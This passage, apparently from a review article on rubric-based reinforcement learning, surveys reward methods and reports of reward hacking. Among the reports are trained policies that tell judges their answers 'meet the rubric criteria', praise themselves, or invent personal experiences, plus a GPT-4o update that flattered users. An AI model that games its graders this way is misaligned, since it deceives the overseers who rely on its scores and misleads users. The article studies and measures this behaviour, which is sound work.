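A point total discards some information even when the verdicts differ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* recovers part of it with a model from educational testing, where examiners have long known that two students with the same number of correct answers may not be equally able. Each criterion has a difficulty $b_k$ and a discrimination $a_k$, which sets how sharply the chance of meeting it rises with the answer's quality $z$:

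$$P(g_k = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_k(z-b_k)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts $a_k$ and $b_k$ from the prompt and the criterion's text, and it is updated on verdicts from the run. The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given an answer's verdicts and a prior centred on zero.

For example, suppose three chest-pain criteria have equal weights, a discrimination of 1 and the difficulties shown below. With a prior variance of 1, the model gives these rewards:

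| Answer | Call (−1.5) | Signs (0) | Medicines (0.5) | Points | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the medicines | met | met | missed | 2 of 3 | 0.18 |
| Leaves out the call | missed | met | met | 2 of 3 | 0.00 |

Almost every decent answer meets an easy criterion, so missing one is strong evidence of a poor answer. (With the logistic curve that many educational tests use, these two answers would still tie.)

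The call counts for more here because it is easy, regardless of its importance. If the difficulties were swapped, with the call hard for the policy and the medicines easy, the answer without the call would rank higher. The method assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric mixes urgent safety advice with useful extras. It also can't help a fully saturated group, because answers with identical verdicts get identical rewards.

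In tests on four datasets, the share of tied pairs fell by 2% to 58%, depending on the policy and dataset. Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of the criteria with the method, compared with 73.4% with the weighted sum. The method made almost no difference to two other policies (−0.2 and +0.1 points), although they also had fewer ties, so ties were probably not what limited their scores. Each setting had one training run, and the score itself measured rubric satisfaction.

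The same model can reduce the amount of judging by choosing the criteria expected to be most informative about the current answers. Judging answers on only half the criteria this way kept the average score within 0.1 points of ordinary training with full judging, and shortened each training step on the medical and science data by 24% to 29%. However, the log then lacks half the verdicts, which is a disadvantage for monitoring.

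### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* changes which criteria are rewarded without writing new ones. At each training step, it removes a random fraction $f$ of a rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt share one random selection, called the mask. Otherwise, one answer might lose credit for a criterion while another kept it, and their rewards would not be comparable. With a shared mask, dividing rewards by the total weight of the remaining criteria rescales the whole group equally, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

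To see what the mask does, let $\delta_{k,i}$ be answer $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Before division by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage $u_i$ is the sum of $w_k\delta_{k,i}$ over the criteria that remain. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_{k,i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

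Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one with all 4 points from a single criterion and the other with 1 point from each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, the expected lead falls to 2 for both, but its standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore adds the most noise when an answer's advantage depends on one criterion, which should make a trick aimed at one criterion harder to learn.

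However, the formula does not distinguish a trick from an essential criterion. The signal for calling emergency services also becomes noisy, because that criterion has the largest weight. The researchers mention exempting essential criteria from dropout but did not test this. They present the variance argument as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

Block Dropout is designed for rubrics that repeat a requirement across several criteria. One medical rubric on a childhood elbow injury has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes after age five, including one that requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". If each criterion drops out independently half the time, all three are absent in only one step out of eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time.

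The table shows average reference-judge scores over steps 400 to 600. The last column shows how much more Block Dropout gained than ordinary dropout, with both at about 50%.

| Run | No dropout | 30% | 50% | Block gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
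| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, disappeared in the repeat run mentioned earlier, which scored 23.1. The block gain of 2.8 in the same row is calculated from that repeat. With two runs of each method, Block Dropout's average lead was only 0.85 points.

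Dropout also reduced the decline but did not stop it. In the 8-billion-parameter science run without dropout, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak. With 50% dropout, it fell 16.4 points. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout.

At 60% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy scored 27.7, which is 0.5 points below ordinary training. The researchers had expected dropout to fail at some point, because the remaining criteria would no longer cover everything that matters. The variance formula can't explain the lower score, since $f(1-f)$ barely changes between 50% (0.25) and 60% (0.24). But the difference from ordinary training is small and the 60% run ended early, so this result is weak evidence of a limit.

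Rubric Dropout still helps identify causes because it adds no criteria and does not change the judge. The reward on the full rubric also stayed nearly the same (98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with 50% dropout in the 8-billion-parameter medical runs), so the policy did not simply learn the rubric less well. For the science answers at step 600, the training judge accepted about 88% to 90% of criteria with or without dropout, but the reference judge accepted 53.4% with dropout and 46.0% without it. Rewarding exactly the same criteria at every step therefore seems to cause part of the damage, at least in science.

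### Adding criteria for new faults

Dropout cannot penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. OnlineRubrics, the method introduced in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), adds criteria during training by comparing the policy's answers with those of a control model. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. For each prompt, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers and turns any difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a weighted criterion. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the ones people wrote.

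The researchers also derive a limit on the harm from missing criteria. If $g_U$ is the policy gradient under the complete rubric and $g_R$ the gradient under the incomplete one, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$. Adding a missing criterion lowers the upper limit on the error, though the actual error may already be zero if every answer meets that criterion. The result assumes that users care about the added criteria, but they may not care about the ones a language model suggests.

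Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general and expert prompts. The rubric scores below come from test prompts with only human-written criteria, so a policy could not score well just by meeting the criteria that o3-mini had added. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows general instructions and is scored by win rate. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

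| Rubric during training | General rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Expert rubric score | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Fixed, human-written | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Plus the same universal criteria for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
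| OnlineRubrics, control is the starting model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control is the previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics beat the fixed rubric on every measure shown, but much of its AlpacaEval gain appears to come from longer responses. Its better-scoring version beat the fixed rubric by 8.6 points before correcting for length and by 2.4 points after. The fixed rubric's 16-point gain over the starting model disappeared after the same correction.

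The method in the fourth row derives criteria from the starting model's answers, which can't contain faults that appear later in training, yet it did almost as well as OnlineRubrics on both rubric scores. Most of the gain on those scores may therefore come from a more complete rubric, so these results do not establish that the fixed rubrics had become outdated. OnlineRubrics uses the policy's current answers and also compares two answers instead of using just one, and either difference could explain its advantage on AlpacaEval.

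In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used changing rubrics to train a research agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Each prompt starts with permanent criteria based on search results. At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled reports and proposes more criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric doesn't cover, and negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying source text verbatim to make citations look accurate. The method then deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps those on which scores vary most.

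Removing the changing criteria lowered the average on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. Staleness could explain the widening gap, but any better reward could also build up an advantage over time. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the changing criteria were not the main source of improvement.

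Deleting criteria whose scores no longer vary between answers is reasonable for the current step, because they contribute nothing to the advantages, but it can cause problems later. If every answer tells the user to call emergency services, a criterion that checks for this advice has no effect until an answer leaves it out. The permanent criteria in Shao and colleagues' method offer some protection against losing such criteria.

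The added criteria can also bring back the problem they are meant to solve. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) reran the method with a 9-billion-parameter model as both rubric writer and judge. In one case, the model copied two existing criteria word for word with their signs reversed. An answer that met one of these criteria gained a point and lost it, which reduced the score differences between answers. The deletion rule checks each criterion separately, and a copy's scores vary as much as the original's, so the rule may keep both.

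### What a successful remedy proves

If an updated rubric trains a better policy, it may have fixed a flaw that was there from the start or addressed the policy's current faults. Only the second explanation involves staleness. *RARE* rules out some other explanations by splitting training runs in two at a checkpoint. One branch kept the old rubric, the other used a revision based on the last three training steps, and both used the same data in the same order. Averaged over three styles of video script, the branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. The revision clearly helped at that point, but it might also have helped from the beginning.

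*MetaRubric* targets a mistake it calls vacuous credit, in which the judge credits content that the answer does not contain. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases after the content that a criterion required was deleted. The method therefore limits the credit for each criterion to the lowest of three scores, which measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports what it says. After each stage of training, it rewrites unclear criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the policy often misses. It keeps a rewrite only if the new wording preserves the original meaning and brings the judge closer to a reference panel on separate answers.

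The researchers then trained a new policy on the final rubric, which they kept fixed. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard and for its image-reading version on a set of dental X-ray questions. The frozen scores are calculated from the drops the paper reports.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard accuracy | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 10.56 | 23.18 |
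| MetaRubric with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| New policy trained on the final rubric | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Full MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric recovered only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains and did no better than the frozen initial rubric, so the gains did not come simply from ending up with a better rubric. The researchers suggest that a rubric helps most when it matches the policy's current errors, which would support staleness as a cause.

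That interpretation is tentative because each configuration had only one run. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO without MetaRubric's changes, also scored 13.28 and 25.72 on the same tests. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points but beat the best alternative algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8. A better algorithm could therefore achieve most of the improvement without changing the rubric.

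Some of the benefit of an adaptive rubric may come simply from changing the rubric, since the random changes in Rubric Dropout helped in science without responding to the policy's faults. Researchers could test this by comparing an adaptive rubric with one that changes equally often but uses revisions made for a different policy. None of these studies includes that comparison.

Measuring task outcomes would also help, because a program can check them without a rubric. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to complete tasks across several apps and used unit tests only for evaluation. The agent completed 81.1% of ordinary test tasks after training with a static rubric, and 82.1% with criteria generated from its own attempts. On harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, the generated criteria did slightly worse, at 59.3% against 60.5%. They helped more when the method also assigned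 credit to individual steps, raising success on the ordinary tasks from 81.9% to 85.3%. The static rubric was the same for every task, so even this gain may come partly from having task-specific criteria.

### Reading the reward curve when the rubric changes

A changing rubric makes the training reward hard to interpret, because the same answer can earn different rewards at different steps. In the herbal-remedy example, adding one criterion lowered a complete answer's reward from 1.0 to 0.71. If the policy then stops recommending the remedy, the reward returns to 1.0, so the reward curve falls and then recovers even though the quality of the answers only improved.

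Some methods keep the reward low by design. Gandhi and colleagues keep a criterion only if at least one answer in the group fails it, so the policy stops earning points for easy criteria as it improves. The reward can then stay flat even as the answers get better.

A team can avoid this confusion by also scoring answers on a fixed, complete rubric that it uses only for logging. With Rubric Dropout, this requires no extra judge calls, because the judge grades every criterion in one call and the mask applies afterwards. Rezaei and colleagues similarly tested their policies on the unchanged human-written criteria ten times per pass through the data.

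The fixed rubric makes checkpoints comparable, but it still has its original gaps, so it would give the herbal-remedy answer 1.0 throughout the run. To include the new criterion in the comparison, the team can save answers from earlier checkpoints and regrade them whenever the rubric changes. Scoring the same answers under both versions shows how much of a jump in the curve comes from the new criteria. At the prices and token counts assumed earlier, regrading 300 saved answers with GPT-4o-mini would cost about 30 cents.

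## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of the studies so far set out to find or prevent reward hacking. Developers also run into it while training models for other purposes, and some describe it in their technical reports. These accounts show how policies exploit rewards in ways nobody planned for, but they are selective because developers choose which problems to publish. Developers rarely report the training step at which a problem began, and few include a comparison run without the fix. Mahmoud and colleagues cite one such report, from Meta, as one of the early signs of reward hacking with rubrics, and note that nobody had yet studied the problem systematically.

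### Answers that vouch for themselves

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. A fine-tuned model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the reward was 1 if a judge found every criterion met and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge rewarded answers that did not meet every criterion.

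In one of the paper's examples, a policy trained with an ordinary Llama 4 Maverick as the judge writes an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party. It then counts its exclamation marks and offers one "final" version after another until the printed example breaks off. The researchers noticed this behavior in the answers and don't mention any warning sign in the training metrics.

They fine-tuned the judge on verdicts from human annotators, which raised its agreement with people (F1) from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. They also added two criteria to every rubric, which require that the answer be free of "weird artifacts" such as long self-evaluations and that it not be cut off. Under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either criterion gets no reward, whereas in a weighted sum of eight equal criteria it would lose only an eighth.

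He et al. write that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with sample answers and give no counts. An answer without self-evaluation can also still break the prompt's instructions. The invitation from the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge contains none, but it has ten exclamation marks where the prompt allows five, and it capitalizes "dragons" in the first paragraph, which the prompt forbids.

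There is better evidence that the training as a whole helped. With o3-mini as the grader, the share of answers meeting every criterion on the team's own benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. The score on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow the instructions, was already high and hardly changed (89.9 to 90.0). Rewarding the fraction of criteria met, instead of requiring all of them, gave only 53.6% on AdvancedIF. The paper lists 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores behind that figure average 52.8%. AdvancedIF counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

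A year later, *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Meta, measured the same habit. In the baseline, a larger teacher model saw the rubric for each science question and wrote answers meant to score as highly as possible. The policy learned to imitate these answers and then trained on the rubric reward, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In the proposed method, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities before the same reinforcement learning.

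At step 600, the researchers used keywords and phrases to flag answers that mentioned the rubric or described their own quality. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with an added instruction not to give credit just because an answer claimed to be correct.

| First stage of training | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
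| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The baseline policy's answer included claims that it presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and it ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks but gave 0.648 to the other policy's answer, which contained actual formulas.

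This check is attractive because it needs only a clearer instruction to the existing judge, not a stronger judge. However, the new instruction may also have made the judge stricter in general. The results in the second row don't rule this out, because the judge regraded less than 2% of that policy's answers. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers from both policies would show whether the judge became stricter overall.

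Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to claim compliance from its teacher. They had instructed the teacher to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric, but its answers may still have contained such claims, which the policy copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. When they removed the instruction to maximize the score in a separate run, the policy learned to write outlines of answers, which earned credit without the required content. The teacher's instructions may therefore have influenced which trick the policy learned, but the judge accepted promises in place of content in both runs.

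The researchers graded their final comparison with GPT-4o-mini, using a stricter procedure. For criteria about content, the model had to quote the supporting passage, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. Policies that had imitated the teacher before reinforcement learning scored 0.682 and 0.815 on the science questions under this procedure, depending on their size. The damage therefore seems to have varied between runs or checkpoints, unless GPT-4o-mini graded more leniently.

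### Reading the answers with the highest rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more deliberate search for such habits. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for creative writing, empathy and instruction following, with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training samples. In the first stages, which covered only a few abilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward spiked.

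The researchers reviewed the saved answers that had earned unusually high rewards and sorted the recurring tricks into types. They then wrote a filter for two of these types. It gives a reward of zero to any answer that opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise for the answer itself. All later stages of training used the filter.

The filter's instructions define praise for the question and self-praise narrowly. An opening counts as praise only if it is about the question, so an answer that opens with "This is a great question" fails, but one that opens with "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. The instructions identify self-praise by patterns such as a closing note that the response is well structured. The paper calls the filter deterministic, but the printed version is a prompt for a language model, which can make mistakes. A policy might also learn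 to praise its own answers in words that the patterns don't cover.

Checking the highest rewards takes almost no effort if the team has saved the answers, but it works best early in training. Once most answers use a trick, as in the run where Wang and colleagues flagged 75.2% of them, the rewards it earns no longer look unusual. Some answers also deserve their high rewards, so someone has to read the text.

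Huang and colleagues report that the filter made training more stable and allowed longer runs, but they give no figures for this, don't say at which step problems began, and don't compare against a run without the filter. The final model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but that gain reflects the whole training method, not just the filter.

One of the paper's examples suggests a fault that the filter would not catch. A user asks, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The untrained model replies that it doesn't have personal moments as humans do. The trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, in prose that isn't especially plain (the narrator's body is "a symphony of ache"). The style rubric shown with this example calls for a narrative voice that feels authentic, with sensory details and no "AI-speak", but has no criterion for truth. Huang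 and colleagues present the answer as a success in controlling style. It might be one as fiction, but as a reply to a sincere question it is a false claim that the rubric encourages.

### When one reward outweighs another

The same team found that rewarding one ability can weaken another, which they call the seesaw effect. Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered scores on two tests of instruction following, Collie and IFEval, by 6.0 and 5.9 points. Training only on instruction following lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points. They therefore trained in stages, starting with instruction following. The final model gained 4.5 points on Collie but still lost 1.9 on IFEval.

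The best-known case of a changed balance among rewards is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI's account describes a combination of several reward signals, with no checklist of criteria for a judge to apply, so this was not a rubric in the strict sense. But changing the balance among such signals can have the same effect as changing the weights in a rubric.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to one of its models made it noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

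This can happen even if every signal stays the same. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.3 higher on user ratings. The frank answer leads by 0.05 if the weights are 1 and 0.5, but the flattering answer leads by 0.10 if both weights are 1. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI, which had no deployment test for sycophancy, released the model and finished the rollout on April 25. After watching early use and user feedback for two days, the company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

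The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, that preference can raise the reward for those answers in training and then make the trained model look good in testing. The same problem arises when the judge used in training also evaluates the model.

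In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. After a longer review, it added sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block releases over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good.

The cause is less certain than the failure itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish a test that removed only the user-rating reward.

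A higher average score also hid a problem in *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a healthcare model built from the open model Kimi-K2.6. The developers trained the model, apparently without reinforcement learning, on examples meant to correct its tendency to omit points that rubrics require. Its average score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601, but its score fell by 0.252 on a subset of conversations and by 0.508 on the corresponding subset of HealthBench Hard. The developers undid this round of training despite the higher averages.

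They then repeated it with cleaner examples, less training and no stock phrases from medical-chart templates, and the Professional score reached 0.634. Because they made all three changes at once, the result doesn't show how much harm the stock phrases had done. If they chose the subset because its scores fell, it was certain to show a drop, and the size of the subset would matter as much as the size of the drop.

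### Why health scores need a correction for length

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) addresses the problem that longer answers can earn more points on HealthBench without being better. Longer answers can contain valuable information, but unnecessary length makes them less useful to patients and clinicians.

OpenAI therefore adjusts its health scores with a method introduced for HealthBench Professional. It ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. With $s$ for the score out of 100 and $\ell$ for the answer's length in characters, the adjusted score is

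$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,\frac{\ell-2000}{500}$$

The penalty $c$ is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and only 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. Scores on Consensus are already near 95, which leaves little to gain from writing more. The adjustment changes the ranking of OpenAI's own models on HealthBench:

| Model | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
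|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest score before the adjustment and the lowest after it. The system card doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 wrote such long answers, so these scores are not evidence that a rubric reward caused the length.

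In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points, while its answers to the study's own test prompts grew by about 3,700 characters. If its HealthBench answers grew as much, the same length penalty would be about 22 points, so the adjusted score would have fallen. This estimate is rough because OpenAI fitted the penalty to its own models, but it is consistent with the rubric-free comparisons, in which the panel preferred the untrained model.

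Other developers have adopted the adjustment, and the penalty they choose can determine whether any gain remains. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a general-purpose model, Apertus-70B-Instruct, for medical use raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points and lengthened its answers by 1,810 characters. The adjustment reduced the gain to 4.6 points, but it used a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, which is OpenAI's figure for HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's figure for the full HealthBench, 2.99, would subtract about 10.8 points and eliminate the gain. Neither figure clearly applies to this model, because its answers were graded by Gemma-4-31B rather than the grader OpenAI used.

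The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's length penalties. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B has a length-adjusted score of 25.3, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol. Their responses average about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so KMed-31B would have appeared to be ahead without the adjustment.

The formula is suitable for comparing ordinary answers but would be risky as a training reward. It gives short answers a bonus, and under the HealthBench penalty an empty answer would gain about 12 points. It also penalizes 500 characters of urgent advice as much as 500 characters of padding. Length is only part of the problem, as the earlier experiment with half the response limit showed.

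Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 80% of 402 prompts from the AdvancedIF benchmark. On the remaining prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while the answers became 33% shorter. The prompts often set limits on length and format, so a longer answer could lose points, whereas most medical criteria give points for additional facts. The score gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the developers used the same held-out prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The average training score peaked in the third of five passes through the data and then fell, a decline that any team could see in its ordinary reward curve.

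## Training runs with a planted judge bias

Developers rarely report when reward hacking started. Some studies, such as *Rubric Dropout*, grade a run with two judges, but either judge could be wrong about whether it has started.

Researchers can get around these problems by deliberately planting a flaw in the judge. Because they know which answers the flaw rewards, they can remove its effect from the score and find the step at which the policy starts to exploit it. They can also train the same model with a judge that lacks the flaw for comparison, and test whether someone who sees only the training log would notice the hacking.

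### A clean judge plus a bonus

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces an environment for such experiments, called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). CHERRL grades every answer twice. One judge applies the rubric as usual and returns a clean score between 0 and 1. The other looks only for one planted feature, and the answer earns a bonus if it has that feature:

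$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and the bonus size $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy trains on the total $R$. The researchers log the clean score but don't use it for training. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

A bonus of 0.5 is large. In the chest-pain example, the two-line answer B has a clean score of 0.5. Ending it with a rewarded phrase would raise its total to 1.0, the same score the complete answer A gets without the phrase.

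The researchers planted four biases, one per run:

- **Lexical:** the judge rewards particular words, such as "empower" in one run and closings like "feel free to ask" in another.
- **Tone:** it rewards blessings and other warm closing phrases.
- **Self-praise:** it rewards answers that commend themselves, the habit that Huang and colleagues found in their own training.
- **Format:** it rewards answers with a particular structure, in this case exactly three parts.

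Each of the four biases was tested on two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, for eight settings in total. VerInstruct is a collection of instructions with constraints that a judge or a program can check. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone biases both reward friendly closings, so they are more alike than their names suggest.

The clean score lacks the planted bias, but it comes from a language model that has other biases. To check the score, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps using the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, so the clean score is accurate enough to show a large fall in quality but not a small one.

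### Dating the onset

The researchers date the onset to when the average total reward exceeds the average clean score by a set amount and the shortcut also appears in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. They use text-matching rules to find the shortcut and average both measures over five steps.

Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. For each pair, they find the first training step that meets both thresholds. They take the most frequent of the 12 results as the onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it.

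Here is an invented run with a bonus of 0.5 and a checkpoint every five steps:

| Step | Answers earning the bonus | Reward gap | High-scoring answers with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14% | 0.07 | 17% |
| 95 | 18% | 0.09 | 22% |
| 100 | 22% | 0.11 | 28% |
| 105 | 26% | 0.13 | 34% |

The loosest pair of thresholds (0.08 and 15%) gives step 95, and the strictest (0.12 and 30%) gives step 105. Of the 12 pairs, two give step 95, four give step 100 and six give step 105. The onset is therefore step 105, with an interval from 95 to 105.

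The reward gap equals the bonus multiplied by the share of answers that earn it, so the clean judge's errors don't affect the gap. With a bonus of 0.5, the three gap thresholds are reached when 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earn the bonus. Deng and colleagues used a much higher threshold of one half.

The second signal is less neutral. An answer counts as high-scoring if its total reward is at least 0.99. An answer that earns the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that threshold, so the shortcut is more common among high-scoring answers than among all answers.

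The paper's formal definition of reward hacking requires that quality has stopped improving, but neither signal measures this. The onset is therefore only the point in training when the shortcut becomes common.

Five of the researchers also rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers from before, around and after the onset, without knowing which training step each answer came from. Pairs of raters gave the same label 85.1% of the time, so people can recognize the shortcuts consistently. The paper doesn't report whether the ratings rose at the calculated onset.

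### Which biases the policy exploited

Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings, all except the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that these behaviours are so rare in those tasks that the policy did not discover them before the run ended.

The table shows when hacking began and how the trained policies scored afterwards. The main benchmark is HealthBench, except for policies trained on VerInstruct, where it is IFBench, a test of instruction following. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

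| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (interval) | Main benchmark | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Untrained model | – | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
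| HealthBench | Untrained model | – | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Every planted bias lowered the main score compared with training on the clean reward alone. The loss ranged from 3.0 points for the lexical bias on HealthBench to 11.3 for self-praise. But on HealthBench, the policies trained with the tone and lexical biases still finished slightly above the untrained model, so they would not count as hacked under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

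The shortcuts that appeared last did the most damage. Self-praise took hold hundreds of steps after the friendly closings, but it lowered scores by about 10 to 11 points on both datasets. This may be because self-praise replaces useful content, while a closing phrase can be added without changing the rest of the answer. Early onset is therefore a poor guide to how serious the hacking will be.

Arena-Hard scores did not reflect all of the damage. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 2.0 points higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a bias, but 9.6 points lower on IFBench. The researchers suspect that the judge in such comparisons favors some of the habits the policies learned. A team that monitored only Arena-Hard would have concluded that the bias was harmless or even useful.

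### The odds ratio between a shortcut and success

The researchers describe each bias by two properties. Discoverability is how soon the policy finds the bias, which they measure by the onset. Exploitability is how quickly the shortcut spreads after the onset.

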